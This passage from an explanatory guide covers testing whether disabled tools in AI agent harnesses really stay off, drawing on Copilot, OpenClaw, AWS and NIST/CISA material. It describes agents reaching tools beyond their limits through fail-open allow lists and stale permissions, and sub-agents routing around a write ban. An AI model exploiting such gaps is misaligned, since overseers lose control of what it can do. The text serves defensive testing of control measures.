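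The shop's tester should therefore let the timer start the nightly job, then read the dispatcher's log to see which tools ran. A sensible answer doesn't prove that `search_help` works, because an agent that cannot use it may answer from an old ticket or from what the model already knows. Searching for an article with a random code would expose that, but it wouldn't show whether the agent found the article with `search_help` or another search tool.

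The test also needs the real model, because the agent can't use an essential tool that the model cannot see. *Write tools (edit, write_file, create_file) not exposed to OpenAI models*, a report by GitHub user bdlst, describes such a fault in version 0.2.1 of GitHub's Copilot SDK. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see and use a session's file-writing tools, but GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 could not see them in an identically configured session. The script that stands in for the model during probes would miss this fault, because it sends its request without reading the list of tools.

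### Controls that block permitted work

Eisele explains in his DZone article that after he widened the pattern on his Bob Shell hook, the hook rejected an edit to a permitted Java file. It looked for the edit's arguments in an object named `input`, as the documentation described, but found no such object, so it returned exit code 2, which blocks the call.

Bob Shell's session output showed the arguments under `parameters`, but the hook's input is a separate interface, so Eisele could not assume that it used the same field. He made the hook accept any of three field names, or a path on its own, and the same edits then passed.

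The faulty hook would have passed a test that tried only forbidden edits. If it couldn't find the arguments, it would also have blocked an edit to the protected configuration file, and Eisele could have mistaken that for proof that his rule worked. His repair carries a small risk because the hook uses the first field it finds. If a request contained two different paths, the hook might check one while the tool wrote to the other.

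Issue 2563 in GitHub's repository described a Copilot CLI agent that used tools its file left out. Issue 3506 describes the opposite fault, in sub-agents that lacked tools their files declared:

| What the agent's file declared | What the sub-agent received |
|---|---|
| reading, search, editing, terminal, other agents, web | `view`, `task`, `apply_patch` |
| reading, search, web, file editing, other agents | `view` |
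| reading, search, web, file editing | `view`, and `edit` for existing files only |

The user was running version 1.0.53 on a Mac, with agents from a plugin. The same agents received all their declared tools in the VS Code editor. Some of them were supposed to write review reports but could not save them in Copilot CLI. As a workaround, they returned the text to the agent that had started them, and the nearest agent with a working write tool saved it.

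A rule in GitHub's documentation may explain part of this. Copilot ignores tool names it doesn't recognise so that one file can serve several products. Some of the declared names may have had meaning only in VS Code. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the last two files in the table declared file editing under the same name, and only one of the sub-agents received an editing tool.

A harness with several layers of policy has more places where a tool can disappear. OpenClaw's *Overview* lists seven possible causes, including sandbox rules, restrictions on the model's provider and an unavailable plugin. OpenClaw's *Configuration* warns that an MCP server may load in a sandboxed session while a separate filter removes its tools before the model sees them. So a message that the server has loaded does not show that the agent can use its tools.

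Normal conversation is also poor evidence that the essential tools work. *OpenClaw Tools Permissions*, a user's blog post, says that after a new installation or an upgrade, the default profile may contain only messaging tools. The agent can then chat normally but can't run a command or open a web page. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, whenever a policy step removes tools, the program logs the rule and the names of those tools. A tester can compare these log entries with the list of essential tools.

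### Tools that depend on disabled ones

The shop's two failures have another cause. When `update_record` changes a customer's address, it first calls `send_email` through the dispatcher to send the customer a confirmation. With the ceiling at 1, the dispatcher blocks the email, and `update_record` stops before saving the address. The matrix does not show this dependence.

The developers could make `update_record` ignore the refusal. The probe would then pass, but a customer would get no warning if a thief had redirected her parcel. They could also let the tool contact the mail server directly, but then the agent could still trigger emails with tier 2 off. They decide to have the tool save the new address and queue the confirmation for staff to send.

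Tools in real harnesses depend on each other in this way. The GitHub user Arithmomaniac reported that switching Copilot CLI to plan mode cut the available tools from about 47 to 4. The agent could still start background agents with `task`, but it lost `read_agent`, the tool that retrieves their results. It also kept PowerShell, an open-ended tool that can do far more than read another agent's output.

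One agent may also depend on a tool that is disabled for another. *Explore sub-agents silently cannot complete file-writing tasks (e.g. write to `/tmp`)*, a report on Cursor's forum, describes read-only sub-agents that were told to save their findings in a file. The ban on writing worked as designed, so they put the findings in their final message instead, and the main agent's next step failed because the file did not exist.

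Disabling one tool can change how an essential tool runs without stopping it. Datzi is an agent harness with tools for running commands, searching the web and controlling a browser. Its `exec` tool normally moves a command to the background after ten seconds, and a separate tool, `process`, manages it from there. According to Datzi's documentation, if an operator disables `process`, `exec` waits for the command to finish and by default stops it only after 30 minutes. A probe that runs a one-second command would pass even though a long command could hold up the agent for half an hour.

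Revoking a credential to disable one tool can break another that relies on it, and the tools' code may not show this dependence. Suppose the shop disables `send_email` by revoking the password of its mail account, and the ticket system uses the same password to collect customers' messages. `read_ticket` still returns old tickets, so a probe with an existing dummy ticket passes, but new complaints stop arriving. To catch this, the tester has to email the shop as a customer would and check that a ticket appears.

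An essential tool's dependence on another tool shows up only when that other tool is off, so the tester has to repeat the essential-tool probes at every ceiling the operator might use. The shop's tiers have only four ceilings, whereas eight individually switched tools would have 2⁸ = 256 on/off combinations.

### Failing closed and failing open

A harness may also have a setting it can't apply, such as a list of permitted tools that names no real tool. It fails closed if it then runs nothing, and fails open if it keeps running without the restriction.

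If an allow list names only unknown tools, or tools from plugins that haven't loaded, Datzi fails open. It logs a warning and ignores the list so that the core tools stay available. OpenClaw used to have the same rule. Its developers added it in January 2026, when the program was called Clawdbot, in a code change titled *fix: guard tool allowlists with warnings*. The rule was still there at the end of that month, after the program had been renamed OpenClaw.

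The rule had changed by May. OpenClaw's *Tools and plugins*, as supplied with version 2026.5.7, describes a harness that fails closed. If no tool matches the allow list, the run stops before the model receives anything.

The tests in the January code change use four core tools (`read`, `write`, `exec` and `session_status`) and a plugin tool called `lobster`. With those five tools, the two rules would work as follows:

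| Allow list | Is the plugin loaded? | January rule | May rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lobster` | no | all four core tools | the run stops |
| `lobster` | yes | all four core tools and `lobster` | `lobster` only |
| `read`, `lobster` | no | `read` only | `read` only |

Under the January rule, an operator who permitted only `lobster` would get an agent that could run shell commands through `exec`. Adding `read` to the list would remove `exec` and leave the agent with fewer tools overall.

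The developers explained this behavior in an earlier change, also titled *fix*. They treated a list containing only plugin tools as a request to add those tools to the usual ones. Someone who writes `lobster` to try out a new plugin probably doesn't want to lose file access. Failing open also keeps an agent useful when a plugin fails to load, which matters if people depend on the agent and nobody is available to repair the settings.

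But an operator who writes an allow list usually wants to keep other tools out, and a warning in a log is easy to miss, like the line in Saxton's transcripts. OpenClaw had a related flaw in its settings for Tlon, a messaging service. GitLab's *GHSA-pw7h-9g6p-c378* (2026) reports that the program treated a deliberately empty allow list as unset, which could silently undo an operator's decision to deny all access. OSV's *CVE-2026-35649* lists versions before 2026.3.22 as affected.

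Failing closed makes the mistake visible. Another reason to do it, according to OpenClaw, is that a model left without tools might invent their results. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* describes a similar approach to sub-agents. If the program can't safely apply a grant of tools, it refuses to create the sub-agent rather than start one that can't do its job.

Blocking an essential tool by mistake causes an outage, perhaps at night and perhaps because of a misspelling. An operator under pressure may then switch off the whole control to get the agent working again. Switching off *openclaw policy engine*, a third-party plugin that checks tool calls, allows every call.

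Harnesses can also combine the two approaches. ZeroClaw, another agent harness, skips unknown names in an allow list but, according to its documentation, will not start if its deny list removes every permitted tool. To prevent deadlock, the third-party policy engine allows every call to its essential tools that passes a check for forbidden patterns. Docker's agent software has a "restricted" mode for unattended runs, which runs commands classified as safe and blocks destructive or unclassified ones without prompting, unless an operator's rule overrides this.

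The shop could follow the same pattern. If the dispatcher can't read the ceiling, it should treat the ceiling as 0 and alert the operator. The agent could still search help articles and read tickets, but it couldn't change a record, send an email or move money. Reading tickets still exposes personal data, so the shop would have to accept that risk or block `read_ticket` as well.

The tester can check this on the copy by deleting the ceiling from the settings file, then putting it back misspelled, and running both sets of probes after each change. `search_help` and `read_ticket` should work wherever the matrix allows them, and the agent's calls to the other six tools should fail.

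## Repeating the check as the system changes

The shop's probes show how the system behaved on the day the tester ran them. If the developers have since upgraded the harness and replaced the payment key, the old results may still be right, but nobody has checked. Repeating every probe after every change would show whether the results still hold, though many changes affect only one or two tools.

### Which changes call for which probes

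To decide what to repeat, the developers need to identify which tools and entry points a change could have affected. In the table, each combination of tool and entry point takes two probes, one with the tool on and one with it off.

| Change | What it may have altered | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Harness upgrade | the dispatcher, and therefore any call | all 32 combinations (64 probes) |
| New MCP server with three tools | the three tools, and any existing tool that shares a name with one of them | 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 probes, plus those for shared names |
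| New agent, used only in the chat window | what one new caller can run | 8 × 2 = 16 probes |
| New payment key | `issue_refund`, and anything else that can find the key | 4 × 2 = 8 probes, a refund from the billing software, and a script that looks for the key |
| `run_script` moves from tier 2 to tier 3 | one tool | 4 × 2 = 8 probes |
| New model | which tools the agent can see and chooses to request | requests in ordinary words and the essential-tool tests, but no direct calls |

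A harness upgrade requires rerunning the full table because nobody outside the vendor can be sure what changed. The November fixes to Copilot CLI affected sub-agents, runs without an interactive session and empty tool lists, and a later upgrade could break any of them again.

After an MCP server is updated, the tester should probe every tool on it. If another company runs the server, that company may change the code behind a tool without the shop installing anything. After a credential changes, the tester should also confirm that the old key no longer works, because a forgotten copy could still be used to issue refunds.

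The probes should again include sessions that were open before the change. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. In an invented scenario close to the shop's situation, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts, and its owners add another company's scheduling component without reviewing the component's privileges. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on stored permissions, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

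Choosing probes this way works only if the developers understand what a change affects. When they put `send_email` in tier 2, they didn't know that `update_record` depended on it, so they wouldn't have chosen to retest `update_record`. The shop should therefore also run the full table on a schedule, perhaps monthly. All 64 probes may take only minutes if a script replaces the model and a copy of the system is ready, so a shop this small could run them all after every change. A company with 200 tools and 10 entry points would need 4,000 probes and has more reason to run only some of them each time.

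### Comparing the intended and actual state

Between probes, a program can look for changes that nobody reported. Dempsey, Eavy and Moore (2017), in *Automation Support for Security Control Assessments*, describe how to do this for US federal systems. In 2011 the government approved a move from authorizing each system every three years to authorizing it continuously. But most organizations can't reassess all their controls by hand as often as they need to. Dempsey and colleagues propose automated "defect checks", which compare a written specification of the system's desired state with the actual state that other programs collect.

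For the shop, a defect check could be a few lines that run every hour:

```python
for caller in callers:
    permitted = from_matrix(caller, intended_ceiling)
    effective = from_dispatcher(caller)
    alert_if_any(caller, "should be off", effective - permitted)
    alert_if_any(caller, "should be on", permitted - effective)
```

The first comparison finds differences between the matrix and the running system. The second finds essential tools that have disappeared. `intended_ceiling` has to come from the operator's own record. If the program took it from the dispatcher, the check would miss a dispatcher stuck at 3, because it would be comparing the dispatcher's value with itself.

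AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* applies the same idea to agents. It has three parts:

1. Agents can reach tools only through a gateway, and the company keeps a version-controlled registry of approved tools. Each entry gives the tool's approved version, the permissions it needs, the sensitivity of its data, and the dates of its security review and of that review's expiry.
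2. A policy engine at the gateway denies every call that no rule explicitly permits.
3. A separate process, outside the path of the calls, compares the registry with what people have actually configured and sends an alert when they differ.

The second part matters because AWS's gateway does not deny calls by default. As soon as a developer adds a tool, any agent that can reach the gateway can use that tool.

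For developers' own machines, AWS describes a list of approved servers that each client program fetches at start-up and then typically every 24 hours, so a server that an administrator removes from the list could keep running for most of a day. AWS also recommends automatically removing tools whose review has expired. This keeps neglected tools away from agents, but it could also switch off `read_ticket` overnight because somebody missed a review date. The shop should treat an approaching expiry date as a change that needs attention.

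AWS sells the gateway, the policy engine and the monitoring services it recommends. Its *Secure agent tool usage* ranks companies on five levels of maturity and names an AWS product at every level above the first. But the design doesn't depend on AWS. The shop could build it from its existing dispatcher, a registry file and the hourly script above.

Even at the top level, AWS pairs automated drift detection with red-team exercises, in which people attack their own system. Drift detection alone would miss several faults that the shop has met or could meet:

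| Fault | Does the comparison find it? | Does a probe find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody registers `merge_accounts` without a tier | yes | only if the tester works from the running registry |
| The nightly job's program still holds the old ceiling | only if the comparison reads that program's memory | yes |
| The dispatcher skips the ceiling check on retried calls | no | yes, if the tester sends a retry |
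| A revoked login still works over an open connection | no | yes, if the connection was open beforehand |
| A script sends mail while `send_email` is off | no | only if the tester tries that route |

The comparison uses only what the system reports about itself, so it can miss behavior that a probe would reveal. In the Amazon Quick case, a comparison of permission profiles would have found nothing wrong, because every profile correctly denied chat. But a comparison can run every hour without accessing any records, and the tester can use its results to decide where to probe next.

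### Release tests and rehearsals

Before each release, the shop can run the relevant probes on the copy of the system and block the release if any disabled tool runs or any essential tool fails. A program can work out the expected results from the matrix, so the developers don't have to maintain a second list. Each fault they find should become a permanent test. For example, every release should now include a check that the nightly job detects a new ceiling without a restart.

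A rehearsal measures how long both the people and the software take to switch off a tier, whereas a release test leaves out the people. If refunds start going wrong on a Sunday, somebody has to decide to switch off tier 3, find the right file and change the right line. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that failures involving agents may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

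On the copy, a script requests a small refund and the deletion of a dummy account every second through each entry point. A manager then tells the operator, without warning, to switch off tier 3. Suppose the rehearsal goes like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The manager gives the order. |
| 14:03:10 | The operator saves a ceiling of 2. |
| 14:03:11 | The dispatcher refuses a tier 3 call for the first time. |
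| 14:03:40 | A deletion that was already running erases its dummy account. |

The last successful call took effect 30 seconds after the tier was switched off and 3 minutes 40 seconds after the manager gave the order. Most of the time after the order went on finding the file. If an attacker with forged approvals were taking a £50 refund every ten seconds, the shop would lose about £1,100 between the order and the last refund. Labelling the switch more clearly would save more money than making the dispatcher faster.

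The second measure is the share of combinations with a current result. A result is current only if no change since the check requires repeating it. Suppose the developers have registered `merge_accounts`, which brings the total to 36 combinations, and moved `run_script` to tier 3, which makes four old results stale. The share is then 28 of 36, or 78%. Counting from the matrix, which still lacks the new tool, would give 28 of 32, or 88%.

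The third is the number of essential tools that the switch wrongly blocks. The shop has to report this number alongside the time, because the fastest way to stop refunds may be to shut down the whole harness.

Most rehearsals should run on the copy. An occasional rehearsal on the live system, at a quiet hour, would also show whether the operator's login works and whether staff know how to make refunds by hand. The live rehearsal should send only the tier 3 probes, with dummy records, after the operator has lowered the ceiling, so it can't replace the timing test on the copy.

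### Evidence for an auditor

For each round, the shop should keep the record of every probe, including the positive controls, so that an auditor can see which calls the tester sent. It should also keep:

- the list of changes since the last round, and the reason for choosing these probes
- the dispatcher's log of the calls it refused
- the failures, their causes and the results of the repeat tests
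- the times from each rehearsal

Records of test failures are worth keeping because they show that the tests can find a fault. The agent should not be able to write to these records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping agents in environments without write access to logs.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes similar advice from the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In October 2026 they published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent oversteps its limits during training or evaluation. The practices include keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs and records of rejected tool calls. Frances M. Green, the lawyer who wrote the article, advises companies to reconcile this record-keeping with their privacy and data-retention rules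 before an incident. The shop's probe records are easy to keep because they contain only dummy data, but a log of refused calls may include real customers' details.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST is writing overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. It renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The overlays for single agents and for groups of agents are still proposals, according to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.

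They may take some time. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, lists the volume on agents last of five and gives 2027 as the series' completion date, if resources allow. NIST planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June, the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, but the project page still listed neither after an October update.

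The January outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down. Its proposed controls include penetration testing, controlling configuration changes, and analysing the impact of changes in a separate test environment. If NIST carries these over to agents, they could support retesting after a change. For now there is no agent overlay, so COSAiS does not require tests of disabled tools or documented limits on them.

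*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is already in use. CISA (2026) released it on 1 May with the NSA and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend much more than documented limits. They advise organisations to:

- restrict agents to approved tools and versions that are "regularly verified as secure"
- compare the registry of agents periodically with the agents actually running
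- audit changes in identities and privileges for drift
- check each request for permission while the system runs
- develop and test procedures for responding to a compromised agent
- regularly assess whether an agent can get around its safeguards

None of these is a legal requirement, and none specifically calls for a test that a disabled tool is off. The last comes closest, but a company could ask its agent to misbehave, watch it decline and record a pass even though no call reached the dispatcher. It could also verify that a tool is secure by scanning its code, which would not show whether the tool stops when an operator switches it off. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, the shop's agent arguably shouldn't have `issue_refund` or `delete_account` at all.

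The October practices are closer to a direct probe. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, before deployment, operators should test their control measures and have people and AI systems attack them. After an incident, according to National Law Review, they should confirm that shutdown mechanisms and permission restrictions work before restarting an agent. It would be hard to confirm that a restriction works without trying something it forbids. But the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents, although others can apply them. The check before a restart also happens only after an incident.

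In the introduction to its standard for government agencies, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends tracking changes in an AI agent's constraints and authorisations, and providing kill switches and a way to restore the last safe state. The introduction does not mention rehearsing the use of the kill switches or the restore process.
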